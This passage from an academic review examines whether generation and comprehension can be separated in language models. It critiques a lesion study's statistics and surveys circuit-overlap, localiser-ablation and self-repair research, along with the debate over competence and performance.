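Each test item has a context, a correct target and a wrong competitor. In an invented example, the context is "The keys to the cabinet", the target is "are" and the competitor is "is". The model passes the comprehension test if it gives the target a higher probability than the competitor. It passes the production test if greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, produces the target.

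GPT-2 passed the comprehension test on 80% of items and the production test on 43%. It passed exactly one of the two tests on 37% of items, compared with the 54% expected if the results were unrelated. Twelve of the 13 models had fewer of these mismatches than expected, and the other, the smallest Pythia, never produced a target. Saldaña Ulloa originally took this as strong evidence that comprehension and production are coupled (*p* = 0.0005).

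But when the target and the competitor are single tokens, a model can't produce the target and fail the comprehension test, unless there is an exact tie. Greedy decoding writes the target only if no other token is more probable, and the competitor is one of those other tokens. The cell for "produces but does not comprehend" is therefore empty by design. The opposite mismatch is easy to get. If the target "are" has a probability of 0.22, the competitor "is" 0.05 and "were" 0.37, the model passes the comprehension test but writes "were". Production is the harder test because the target must be more probable than tens of thousands of tokens instead of one.

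The empty cell also explains the apparent coupling. Let *c* and *p* be the shares of items on which a model passes the comprehension and production tests. If every production success is also a comprehension success, the model passes exactly one test on *c* − *p* of the items. If the results were unrelated, the share would be *c*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *c*). The difference is

[*c*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *c*)] − (*c* − *p*) = 2*p*(1 − *c*)

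For GPT-2 this is 2 × 0.43 × 0.20 = 0.17, the gap between the expected 54% and the observed 37%. The expression is positive for any model that sometimes produces the target and sometimes fails the comprehension test. All twelve models were bound to look coupled, so a significance test that treats each one as a coin toss is meaningless.

The original items were also flawed because neither of their two families let both scores vary. The models passed the comprehension test on every item in one family and failed the production test on every item in the other.

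### Longer targets

The proof does not cover targets of more than one token, because greedy decoding chooses each token without taking later ones into account. Suppose the target's two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and the competitor's have 0.4 and 0.9. Greedy decoding produces the target, provided no other second token has a probability above 0.3, even though the whole competitor is more probable (0.36 against 0.15). This result would fill the empty cell, but it would be odd to call it a failure of comprehension when the cause is the decoding method.

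Saldaña Ulloa also scored phrases by their average log-probability per token, which compares two phrases fairly only if they have the same number of tokens. For example, a one-token target with a probability of 0.4 scores −0.92, while a two-token competitor with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9 scores higher, at −0.65, even though its total probability is only 0.27. The empty cell can therefore be filled without this bias only if the target and competitor have the same number of tokens, and at least two each. In a pool of 50 items built for the purpose, only one met this condition for both GPT-2 and Pythia, which tokenize text differently.

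### Comparing two kinds of damage

Even if an intact model can't produce a word without passing the comprehension test, a lesion might still harm one ability more than the other. Saldaña Ulloa therefore disabled one component at a time (either a single attention head or the whole attention or feed-forward part of a layer) and replaced the pass marks with continuous scores. Let *a*, *b* and *c* now stand for the average log-probabilities of the target, the competitor and the model's most probable token.

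comprehension = *a* − *b*

production = *a* − *c*

The production score is zero when greedy decoding would write the target and negative otherwise.

A natural measure of a lesion's selectivity is the fall in comprehension minus the fall in production, but a one-point fall in one may not be equivalent to a one-point fall in the other, so the two need a common scale. The damage was also very uneven. In GPT-2, the largest fall in production was more than 100 times the median.

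Such extremes can turn a measure of selectivity into a measure of how badly the lesion broke the model. The covariance between the difference and the total is

cov(*x* − *y*, *x* + *y*) = var(*x*) + cov(*x*, *y*) − cov(*y*, *x*) − var(*y*) = var(*x*) − var(*y*)

If production damage varies more than comprehension damage, larger lesions tend to look more selective for production. After one method of rescaling, the variance of production damage was still 40 times that of comprehension damage. If the two kinds of damage were uncorrelated, that ratio would produce a correlation of (1 − 40)/(1 + 40), or −0.95, between the selectivity index and total damage. Saldaña Ulloa tried three indices, whose correlations with lesion size ranged from −0.88 to −0.97. In every architecture, each index classed the largest lesions as "selective".

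Saldaña Ulloa blames this on linear rescaling in general, which is slightly too strong, because dividing *x* and *y* by their own standard deviations across all the lesions makes their variances equal and so removes the covariance. But this wouldn't help much in practice, because a few catastrophic lesions would largely determine both standard deviations and would still have the most extreme differences, in either direction.

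Ranking the lesions works better. One ranking orders them by comprehension damage and the other by production damage, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The two rankings contain the same numbers in different orders, so their variances are equal and the covariance is exactly zero. With ranks, the measured correlation with lesion size fell to 0.01.

Comparing such ranks reduces statistical power, because the difference between two of them can never exceed 1. If the ranks were paired at random, the chance of a gap larger than *t* would be about (1 − *t*)². Among 400 lesions, we would expect 400 × 0.04², or 0.64, to have a gap above 0.96, so a gap that large would be unremarkable. Saldaña Ulloa tested several hundred sites, and the largest gap in the shuffled data reached 0.96. To stand out, a lesion would have to be almost the most harmful for one ability and almost the least harmful for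 the other.

Much of this loss of power comes from searching the whole model. A researcher who named a single site in advance would need a gap of only about 0.78 for significance at the 5% level, since 0.22² is just under 0.05. Naming a site in advance requires a good reason to suspect it, which nobody seems to have had here.

The scale problem also matters less for a double dissociation than for the search for one selective lesion, because a crossover compares the two lesions on each test.

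### One term in both scores

Saldaña Ulloa next asked whether lesions that harm comprehension also tend to harm production. He controlled for each lesion's severity, measured by how much it changed the model's next-token probabilities overall. The two kinds of damage were correlated in all three models, with rank correlations between 0.22 and 0.48.

However, both scores contain *a*, the target's log-probability, so anything that changes *a* changes both. The invented figures below are natural logarithms, with "are" as the target, "is" as the competitor and "were" as the most probable word.

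| Model | *a* ("are") | *b* ("is") | *c* ("were") | Comprehension, *a* − *b* | Production, *a* − *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | −1.5 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Lesion 1 | −2.5 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Lesion 2 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lesion 3 | −1.5 | −3.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 | −0.9 |

Lesion 1 makes "are" less probable, and both scores fall by exactly one point. Many lesions like this would make the two scores correlate strongly, whether or not the model has separate mechanisms for the two abilities. Even if *a*, *b* and *c* varied independently and by equal amounts, the two scores would correlate at 0.5.

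In the real data, changes in *a* alone accounted for 96% of the variance in production damage and 57% of the variance in comprehension damage. Saldaña Ulloa then removed the shared term by comparing changes in *b* with changes in *c*. The correlation fell to 0.13, which was borderline distinguishable from chance. Removing the effect of *a* by regression instead left no correlation distinguishable from chance.

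This invalidates the evidence for coupling but does not show that comprehension and production are uncoupled. The target's log-probability might reflect knowledge that people would use both to recognise the right word and to write it. If so, removing *a* would remove the shared ability along with the artefact. These scores can't distinguish the two possibilities.

They also can't give a double dissociation much meaning. Lesions 2 and 3 in the table form one, since lesion 2 lowers only comprehension and lesion 3 lowers only production. But the lesions only favour different wrong words, with one making "is" more probable and the other making "were" more probable. It would be a stretch to describe this as damage to reading and damage to writing.

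### The matrices at either end

Saldaña Ulloa kept one positive result, about the first and last steps of a model's calculation. The input embedding is a matrix that turns each token into a list of numbers. The output embedding is a matrix that turns the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 and OPT use the same matrix for both, while Pythia learns two separate ones.

An index averaged four measures of how similarly the input and output matrices arrange the vocabulary, such as whether a token has the same neighbours in both. Two unrelated random matrices would score 0, and two identical ones would score 1. The six Pythia models scored between 0.23 and 0.35. In one of them, the matrices became more similar early in training and then partly diverged. The output matrix ended up about 3.2 times as far from its starting point as the input matrix did.

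Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, had already found that output matrices change more early in training. They also found that when a model uses one matrix for both input and output, the output role gives it a stronger signal early in training, so it comes to resemble a separate output matrix more than a separate input matrix.

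Saldaña Ulloa describes Pythia's two matrices as a single "entangled" code for reading and writing. The same scores would equally support calling them two related codes, because the scores are closer to the floor than to the ceiling. More importantly, neither matrix serves only one ability. A model needs the output matrix to answer a comprehension question and the input matrix to process its own half-written story. The layers in between could be shared by both abilities or specialised for one without changing the index.

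Developers can also determine the top score by choosing whether a model uses one matrix for both input and output tokens or a separate matrix for each. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion weights use one matrix, while those with 8 billion or more use two. It would be strange to conclude from this that comprehension and generation separate somewhere between those sizes.

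### How far the proof reaches

The empty-cell proof is sound, but it does not establish Saldaña Ulloa's broader conclusion that reading and writing are "not separately addressable at all" at a model's output. The proof concerns a greedy choice and a comparison between two tokens in the same context. Saldaña Ulloa reasons that any two scores calculated from one set of next-token probabilities must share terms, but *b* and *c* share none, even within one context. They do affect each other slightly, because all the probabilities must add up to 1.

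The proof also does not apply when the comprehension question comes in a new prompt. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a case that belongs in the supposedly empty cell. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, gave "fruit" as the most probable next token after "Olives are a kind of", but answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. This does not contradict the proof, because the second answer comes from a different set of probabilities and is a choice between "yes" and "no".

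One answer about olives is weak evidence of a dissociation, and many people who know some botany would hesitate over it too. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues also compared the two kinds of score across many pairs of things and categories. The correlation was 0.76 overall, but only 0.55 among the true pairs and 0.45 among the false ones. Much of the overall agreement therefore came from both scores separating true pairs from false ones. This agreement could not have come from a shared log-probability, because one score used the category word and the other used "yes" and "no".

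Changing the prompt may not change the model's behavior much. When Marklová and colleagues compared prompts to write a poem with prompts to rate it, the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the poem's words under the two kinds of prompt correlated at 0.97 to 0.98. The difference shrank as the model processed more of the poem. They say it is unclear how meaningful a difference of this size is.

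A model's judgements about language may draw on different knowledge from the probabilities it assigns to text. Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this in 21 open models. Prompted answers and direct probabilities were both accurate on grammar. But a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model, so there was no sign that the answers were based on the model's own probabilities.

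*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) raises the possibility that a model judges grammar using facts about language, much as someone might know a bread recipe, and generates text using a different kind of knowledge. But this interpretation rests on a failure to find self-knowledge, and a lesion study would still have to show that damage can affect either judging or generating without affecting the other.

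Saldaña Ulloa's comprehension test is also narrow because comparing "are" with "is" mainly tests grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) gives theoretical grounds for using closely matched strings like these to study a model's grammatical knowledge. But a model could choose the right verb every time and still misunderstand who has the keys, so the comparison is a poor measure of whether it comprehends a text.

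In the paper's discussion, Saldaña Ulloa writes that the project included no lesion study, although the results section reports one and explains why it failed. The discussion also describes the models as showing no dissociation in behaviour. Both remarks look like leftovers from an earlier draft. The second could mislead readers, because a test that cannot detect a dissociation provides no evidence against one.

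### Designs that might escape

Saldaña Ulloa suggests scoring longer answers against a reference. This would remove the shared term if researchers scored the text the model writes instead of the probability it gives to one target. A wrong answer can be more probable than a right one, as Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*. One of their prompts required an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets, and a short email with only a few was more probable than one that followed the instruction. A program that counts the placeholders would fail the first email and pass the second.

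The researchers could then ask comprehension questions about similar emails in separate prompts. Half the correct answers should be "yes" and half "no", so that a lesion that only makes the model agree more often does not look like a change in comprehension. The aphasia batteries in the previous section used separate questions, but they had too few items and too little control over the answer options.

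If researchers want to keep using probabilities in separate prompts, they need to allow for how common each answer is. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but a model will name helium far more often. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues propose comparing how probable an answer is when the prompt asks for a correct answer and when it asks for an incorrect one. Under simplifying assumptions,

odds that the answer is correct = P(answer | asked for a correct one) / P(answer | asked for an incorrect one)

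Suppose the two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.004 for helium, and 0.001 and 0.00001 for oganesson (all invented). Both ratios are 100, so a consistent model should accept both answers with equal confidence. Without this correction, a lesion that made the model favour common words would seem to damage its knowledge of oganesson. The method depends on the model being good at giving wrong answers on request, which developers don't usually train it to do.

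With scores like these, a lesion study could look for a crossover, which would not need a common scale. Researchers could choose two lesions using half of the items, then test both on the other half. Ideally, they would also test copies of the model trained from different starting weights. Finding a crossover would not be easy even with separate prompts, because a lesion that ruins the model's handling of prompts in general would lower both scores.

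Saldaña Ulloa also suggests training a model with separate pathways for reading and writing. This would mainly be useful for checking the method, because researchers would know in advance which lesions should harm comprehension and which should harm production. If the test missed the difference in that model, its failure to find one in GPT-2 would be very weak evidence that none exists. A second model, built so that both tasks had to use the same pathway, would show how often the test finds a difference that isn't there.

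An existing model with separate stacks for input and output, such as Google's T5, is not an adequate substitute. Saldaña Ulloa compared the activations in the two stacks of four such models and found large differences, but the design makes some difference almost inevitable. Shuffling the words in each sentence, which destroys most of its meaning, changed the measured separation by only 0.02 on average. The stacks also don't separate comprehension from production cleanly, because the output stack has to read what it has already written to continue.

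## Circuits for grammar and for reasoning, and the limits of ablation

The best-developed search for separate mechanisms in language models concerns the division between formal and functional linguistic competence, rather than between generation and comprehension. Mahowald and colleagues define formal competence as the abilities people need to produce and comprehend a language, such as the ability to choose "are" after "The dogs in my bedroom". Functional competence consists of the further abilities people need to use language in the world, including reasoning, world knowledge and keeping track of a situation. Working out that a 15-year-old can't go to a bar, for example, takes functional competence.

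The distinction comes from research on people. Patients with global aphasia lose nearly all ability to speak or understand language, yet some can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. Brain imaging also shows that the language areas respond when people read or produce sentences but not when they do arithmetic or logic. Mahowald and colleagues suggest that models may need a similar separation to use language as people do, and that it could emerge in training without anyone designing it.

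Formal competence includes both producing and comprehending language, so this division differs from the one between generation and comprehension. Finding it in a model would not show that generation and comprehension are separable, but researchers could use the same methods to test whether they are.

### How researchers find a circuit

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights each. They treated each attention head and feed-forward block as a node, with an edge to every later node that receives its output. A circuit is a small set of these edges that can do a task almost as well as the whole model.

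Each task uses pairs of prompts that need different answers. "The keys on the cabinet" needs a plural verb, and "The key on the cabinet" a singular one. The model's score, *m*, is the probability it gives to plural verbs minus the probability it gives to singular ones. To test a circuit, the researchers run the model on the "keys" prompt, but make every edge outside the circuit carry what it would carry on the "key" prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

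*F* = (*m*ᶜ − *m*₀) / (*m* − *m*₀)

Here *m*ᶜ is the score with only the circuit working normally, and *m*₀ is the score when everything comes from the "key" prompt. If *m* is 0.8, *m*₀ is −0.6 and *m*ᶜ is 0.59 (invented numbers), the faithfulness is 0.85.

Testing millions of edges one at a time would take too long, so Hanna and colleagues estimated the effect of each:

effect ≈ (change in what the edge carries) × (sensitivity of the score to that change)

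They ranked the edges by the size of this effect and kept the fewest that gave a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

The five formal tasks covered subject-verb agreement, gendered pronouns, words such as "ever" that need a negative, plurals of invented nouns, and categories ("Roses are a type of..."). The functional tasks included working out who received a gift, remembering which object was in a box, and naming a country's capital.

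### Little overlap anywhere

Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. Two 100-edge circuits that share 20 edges have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. They also measured each circuit's faithfulness on the other tasks.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
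| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The circuits for formal and functional tasks barely overlap, but the circuits for different formal tasks barely overlap either. If low overlap were enough to show separate systems, these models would have a separate system for almost every point of grammar. By contrast, the human language network responds to syntax and word meaning in the same areas.

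An overlap of 0.11 is still well above chance, since two random circuits that each contain 2% of a model's edges would have an expected overlap of about 0.01. The circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming a capital's country had an overlap of only 0.43, although the two tasks are almost the same. Differences in size also limit the score. The agreement circuits contained 0.71% of the edges on average, and the circuits for remembering an object's colour contained 3.00%. At those sizes, the overlap would be only 0.24 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

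Formal and functional circuits may overlap because the functional tasks also use sentences. Hanna and colleagues tested this with sums written in symbols and a task that repeated random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average. Most of the edges common to every circuit connected feed-forward blocks, at all depths of the model. Excluding the common edges at least halved the circuits but reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

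The method could also miss a grammar system that all the formal tasks share. If an edge carries the same activation for "key" and "keys", its estimated effect is zero, even if the model depends on it. The circuit might therefore leave out the parts of the model that determine that a verb should come next, so low overlap between grammar circuits is weak evidence against a common system.

The faithfulness results give more support to a division between formal and functional tasks. On formal tasks, circuits from other formal tasks did better than circuits from functional tasks, and the reverse held on functional tasks, which has the form of a double dissociation. A clustering program also grouped all five formal tasks together, and the division was clearer when the researchers analysed nodes or single neurons instead of edges. But a typical formal circuit recovered only about a ninth of the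 model's performance on another formal task, so most of the circuits being compared fail at the task they are tested on.

### Language-selective units

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) borrowed the localiser, a test that neuroscientists use to find a person's language areas by comparing brain responses to sentences and to strings of non-words. They gave models 240 of each and recorded the activations after every layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 activations each, or 131,072 units in total.

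They selected the units whose activations were most reliably larger for sentences, then set 0.125% to 1% of all units to zero. The table gives average scores on three sets of language tests for four of the ten models.

| Model | Undamaged | 0.125% removed, selective | 1% removed, selective | 1% removed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 71% | 69% | 58% | 69% |
| Gemma-2B | 70% | 45% | 38% | 60% |
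| Llama-2-7B | 72% | 52% | 40% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 75% | 56% | 76% |

The selected units clearly matter more than random ones, but this is not yet a dissociation, because it does not show that any other ability was spared. In a news article for the researchers' university, EPFL, Petersen (2025) quotes one of them, Martin Schrimpf, as saying that the damaged model could probably still do everything else, though they had not tested this. But the paper itself points out that a model without these units can't understand its input, and so can't do any task presented in words.

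Hanna and colleagues suggest that the damage may instead come from removing units with unusually large activations. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and even recording those values less precisely can ruin a model. A search for large differences in activation is likely to pick these units. A better control would remove units with equally large activations but no preference for sentences.

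The localiser also did badly on other abilities. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used it to look for units specific to arithmetic and to theory of mind, which is reasoning about what other people believe. They tested 11 language models and five models that also process images. Removing the selected 1% of units did not do significantly more damage than removing random units or the least active ones. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units did the most damage. Removing the arithmetic units even impaired theory of mind more than removing the units selected for it.

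These results also raise doubts about using inactive units as a control. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) used this control in 20 models and concluded that theory of mind and pragmatics share some units. However, it improves on the original language study by including basic language tests that the lesion should not affect.

Ablation results also depend on how neurons are ranked. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese and to English in 17 models. Removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but removing the English neurons did not reliably harm English more than Chinese. With a different ranking method, this asymmetry reversed.

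A test that combined the two lesions was positive in all 17 models, but it can be positive without a crossover. In a made-up example, the Chinese lesion adds 5 points of error on Chinese and 2 on English, while the English lesion adds 1 point on each. The combined selectivity is (5 − 2) + (1 − 1) = 3, even though the Chinese lesion raises error more than the English lesion in both languages.

### Clearer divisions in larger models

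Two later studies found more overlap between grammatical tasks than Hanna and colleagues did. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 67 syntactic phenomena in English. They located the relevant units by comparing responses to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and found that the models used the same units for different types of agreement. The findings are compatible, because types of agreement are more alike than the five formal tasks in Hanna and colleagues' study.

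Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. For each of 46 tasks from four domains, they estimated which 0.1% of feed-forward neurons mattered most. These sets of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. They then disrupted the neurons for one task while the model did another.

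| Neurons disrupted | Loss of accuracy, same domain | Loss of accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Arithmetic, logic and code | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Damaging a domain's own neurons also impaired its tasks much more than damaging another domain's neurons did. A simple trade-off can't explain this pattern, because the undamaged models did better than either kind of damaged copy. This is much stronger evidence of a double dissociation than any study of generation and comprehension has produced.

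The evidence is less clear about what the division separates. Five of the eight language tasks depend on whether something is singular or plural, so the neurons used for those five may overlap because the tasks all involve number, not because they involve grammar in general.

Han and colleagues also tested GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2 the three kinds of reasoning did not separate, which suggests that their separation in the larger models reflects reasoning and not just vocabulary. But language still separated from everything else, so that division can appear without successful reasoning and might come from differences between the prompts or answers. Han and colleagues did find that similarity in meaning between the prompts could not fully explain the overlap in the larger models.

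The language neurons may also be specific to choosing an answer. Han and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, so neurons that help to read the earlier words could easily be missing from the list. This may be why removing AlKhamissi and colleagues' units left models unable to follow any prompt, while disrupting Han and colleagues' language neurons barely affected reasoning.

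### Intact parts that compensate

Subtractivity, the assumption that undamaged parts keep working as before, often fails in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two known examples of self-repair. GPT-2 has heads that copy the right name when the task is to say who received a gift. When researchers disable those heads, backup heads that normally do very little take over. In the "hydra effect", another head or layer makes up for the loss of an important one.

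Self-repair means that a model can lose a component it normally uses and still pass the test. Coltheart's version of subtractivity allows for this, since the backup heads were there before the damage. But an intact score does not prove that the component played no part.

Disabling components one at a time is therefore not enough. Chen, Jin and colleagues found three edges in GPT-2 that form a path from the input to the output on the gift task. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Testing only single edges would have made all three seem unnecessary.

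### What to put in place of a missing part

An ablation must replace the removed activation with some value, and zero is the simplest choice. But activations are seldom zero in normal use, so the model might fail because its later layers receive unfamiliar inputs, even if it did not need the removed information. This violates the assumption of subtractivity in another way, because the lesion adds a disturbance as well as removing a part.

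Replacing an activation with its average over many prompts usually does less harm, but the average of a "singular" activation and a "plural" one may be a value that no real prompt produces. Hanna and colleagues prefer the activation from a matched prompt, which is a value the model produces naturally, although the combination of activations from two prompts could still be unusual.

Swapping in activations from a matched prompt also removes less information. One of Han and colleagues' arithmetic tasks pairs 86 + 15 with 86 + 16. Language neurons would probably have almost the same activations on both, so swapping them would change very little, and it would not be surprising if the model could still add. Han and colleagues report similar results with zeros and averages, which matters because those replacements do remove what the two prompts have in common.

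The choice of ablation method can also change which circuit researchers find. Chen, Jin and colleagues used an older search method on GPT-2's gift task, removing edges that seemed unimportant. The resulting circuits averaged 353 edges when they replaced the removed edges' activations with those from another prompt, and 2,195 when they used zeros. Accuracy was similar, at 91% and 88% respectively.

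### Different circuits for the same task

Glymour's analysis of patients assumed that losing a part abolishes every ability that uses it. That assumption fails if a model can do the same task in several ways. To look for alternatives, Chen, Jin and colleagues found one circuit, then penalised the edges it used when searching for others. They set everything outside each circuit to zero.

On the gift task, they found two circuits in GPT-2 with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each scored 100% on its own, although the two shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On grammar tests, two circuits with an overlap of 5.1% scored 96.8% and 92.6%. Across 20 searches on these tests, 5,289 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 37 appeared in all of them.

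Two circuits for the same task can therefore overlap less than Hanna and colleagues' formal and functional circuits did. The numbers are not directly comparable, because this search deliberately avoided overlap and used a different model and kind of ablation. Still, the result shows that low overlap alone can't establish that two tasks use different mechanisms.

Chen, Jin and colleagues go further and conclude that these alternative circuits are all present and active when the model works normally. Their results don't quite show this, because GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges in their analysis, and a search through so many combinations of edges might assemble a working circuit that the model doesn't normally use.

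The 96 shared edges may also be important despite their small number. Removing the first circuit left all but those 96 of the second circuit's edges in place, yet the remaining model got only 46% right, about what guessing would give. Either the shared edges were important, or other edges interfered with the second circuit.

Another of their tests is more worrying for Hanna and colleagues' approach. Using a simpler version of the same method for estimating the effects of edges, they changed only the names in the gift prompts and got different circuits for the same task. Two researchers could therefore get different circuits from identical copies of a model, even though identical copies satisfy universality, the assumption of a common design.

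### A necessary part with an unknown role

Even when ablation reliably harms a task, it may not show what the disabled part did. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three models. One group of five heads seemed to help Qwen2.5-7B add and subtract clock times. Disabling them cut the probability of the right answer on these problems to about 15% of its former value. On the next most affected type of task, the probability fell to about 62% of its former value.

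The most important head in the group looked like a good candidate for signaling whether to add or subtract. A simple program could read task information from the selected heads' activations. Restoring the most important head's normal activations while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

Quirke then copied the head's activations from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the activations carried the instruction to add, copying them should have made the answer to the addition problem more likely. The log-probability of that answer rose by 1.21, but in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the corresponding log-probability rose by 1.34. The head therefore seems to carry general information about the prompt, not a specific instruction to add.

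Farah raised this difficulty about brains, where a symptom may not show what the damaged part used to do. An attention head can be necessary for addition without doing the arithmetic, as a power supply is necessary for a calculator.

Quirke found no clean transfer in any of the heads tested, but ran the full test on only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task. The method might also miss a real instruction. In a separate check, adding a known task signal to Qwen's activations raised its success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite. The failures are good evidence against assigning a role based on ablation alone, but they are not evidence that no part of the model carries the instruction.

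### Applying this to generation and comprehension

Low overlap between a generation circuit and a comprehension circuit would mean little by itself. Researchers would also need to measure the overlap between two comprehension circuits, between two generation circuits, and between circuits found by repeating the search on one task. Separate mechanisms would become more plausible only if the overlap between generation and comprehension were clearly lower than all three.

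Existing circuit methods are also better suited to comprehension questions than to writing. They need paired prompts and usually a one-token answer, whereas a story has hundreds of tokens and many acceptable versions. Testing only the next word of a story would have the same scoring problems as Saldaña Ulloa's study.

Han and colleagues' design would be easier to adapt. Researchers could have a model both write and answer questions about the same four domains, find the important neurons for each of the eight combinations, and disrupt each set while the model does the other seven tasks. If disrupting the neurons for writing about physics also impaired answers to physics questions but not writing about people, the neurons would be specific to the subject. If it impaired other writing but not answers to physics questions, that would favour a separation between generation and comprehension. Researchers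 should rank neurons at every token, not just the last one of the prompt, and repeat the test with the neurons' activations replaced by zeros, by averages and by activations from matched prompts.

Quirke's heads could also provide specific sites to test, whereas Saldaña Ulloa's study had none and had to search the whole model. Restoring one head in Llama-3-8B during the prompt repaired all the damage on questions about digits. In Qwen, restoring a head used for arithmetic during the prompt repaired only 2% of the damage, because the model needed that head mainly while answering. Researchers could look for both kinds of head in one model, then test whether disabling them affects comprehension and generation differently. They would need answers of similar length and new material, since a head that matters when a model reads a sum may not matter when it reads a story.

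## From separable abilities to a verdict on understanding

Suppose a study found, as none yet has, that one damaged copy of a language model was better than another at generation but worse at comprehension, and that the undamaged model did best at both. This would show that the two abilities depend partly on different parts of the model. It would not show that the undamaged model writes without understanding, because that model passes the comprehension tests. Similarly, a stroke can leave a person able to write but not read, and nobody infers from this that healthy adults can't read what they write.

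A verdict against the undamaged model needs an observation about that model and three further premises:

1. The model writes good text but fails comprehension tests about it.
2. It fails because it lacks an ability, not because something stops it from using the ability.
3. Anything that understood the text would have this ability.
4. The good writing is not itself enough to show understanding.

A double dissociation supports only the claim that good writing can survive without comprehension. A damaged copy of the model that writes well but fails every comprehension test would show this.

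The observation has some support, since the models that West and colleagues tested often failed questions about their own texts. But the models also answered many correctly, so the failures better support a conclusion about particular texts than one about everything a model writes.

### Slips and missing abilities

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". Nobody concludes that the speaker doesn't know the past tense of "swim", because people misspeak when their attention or memory lapses. Psychologists are similarly careful with babies, who drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity but stare longer at an object that floats without support.

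*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that researchers apply this distinction between competence and performance to models in only one direction. They readily suspect that a model passed a test without having the ability, as a student might by cheating, but rarely consider that it failed despite having the ability, as an anxious student might.

Some models fail in this second way. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a small network that learned to add numbers on a loop, as people add hours on a clock. It formed a general method but kept failing new sums because memorised answers interfered with the method. They also describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculation before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars for glow sticks because something was "too big". After a few repetitions it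 favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer.

This kind of excuse can go too far. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, but almost any system could meet a standard with enough help. In one dispute they recount, models did badly on letter puzzles that used a scrambled alphabet. The models' defenders replied that the puzzles require counting, which the models can't do reliably without running a program. But if a program does the counting, it is unclear how much of the success is due to the model.

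Their own criterion is stricter, because it counts a demand as auxiliary only if the demand is conceptually independent of the ability in question. In a comprehension test, naming an option by its letter is clearly independent, but keeping track of who did what in a long story is not, because that is a large part of comprehending the story.

Researchers can also be too generous to people. In one comparison, people handled verb agreement in deeply nested sentences better than language models did, but only the people had received training and feedback. When the prompt included a few examples, the models did as well or better. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring other systems against an inflated idea of human competence. West and colleagues risked this when they assumed, without testing, how well people answer questions about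 their own writing, though their assumption is probably right for short texts.

### Errors that people would not make

Critics can reply that "swimmed" is a human kind of mistake and that models make other kinds. In Mancoridis and colleagues' example, GPT-4o explained the rhyme scheme but tried to rhyme "out" with "soft". It is hard to imagine a person doing both within a minute.

An error can look stranger than it is. Firestone describes image classifiers that confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from the same kind of list chose the classifiers' labels more often than chance would predict.

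In another case, nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Firestone could not attribute this failure to the images, the answer options or the choice of task, and accepts it as a deep difference between the networks and people. Whether a failure persists after researchers remove such obstacles therefore matters more than how odd it looks.

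Even a fair standard may give a human lapse and a model's lapse different weight. The strength of a failure as evidence against an ability is

P(fails | lacks the ability) / P(fails | has the ability)

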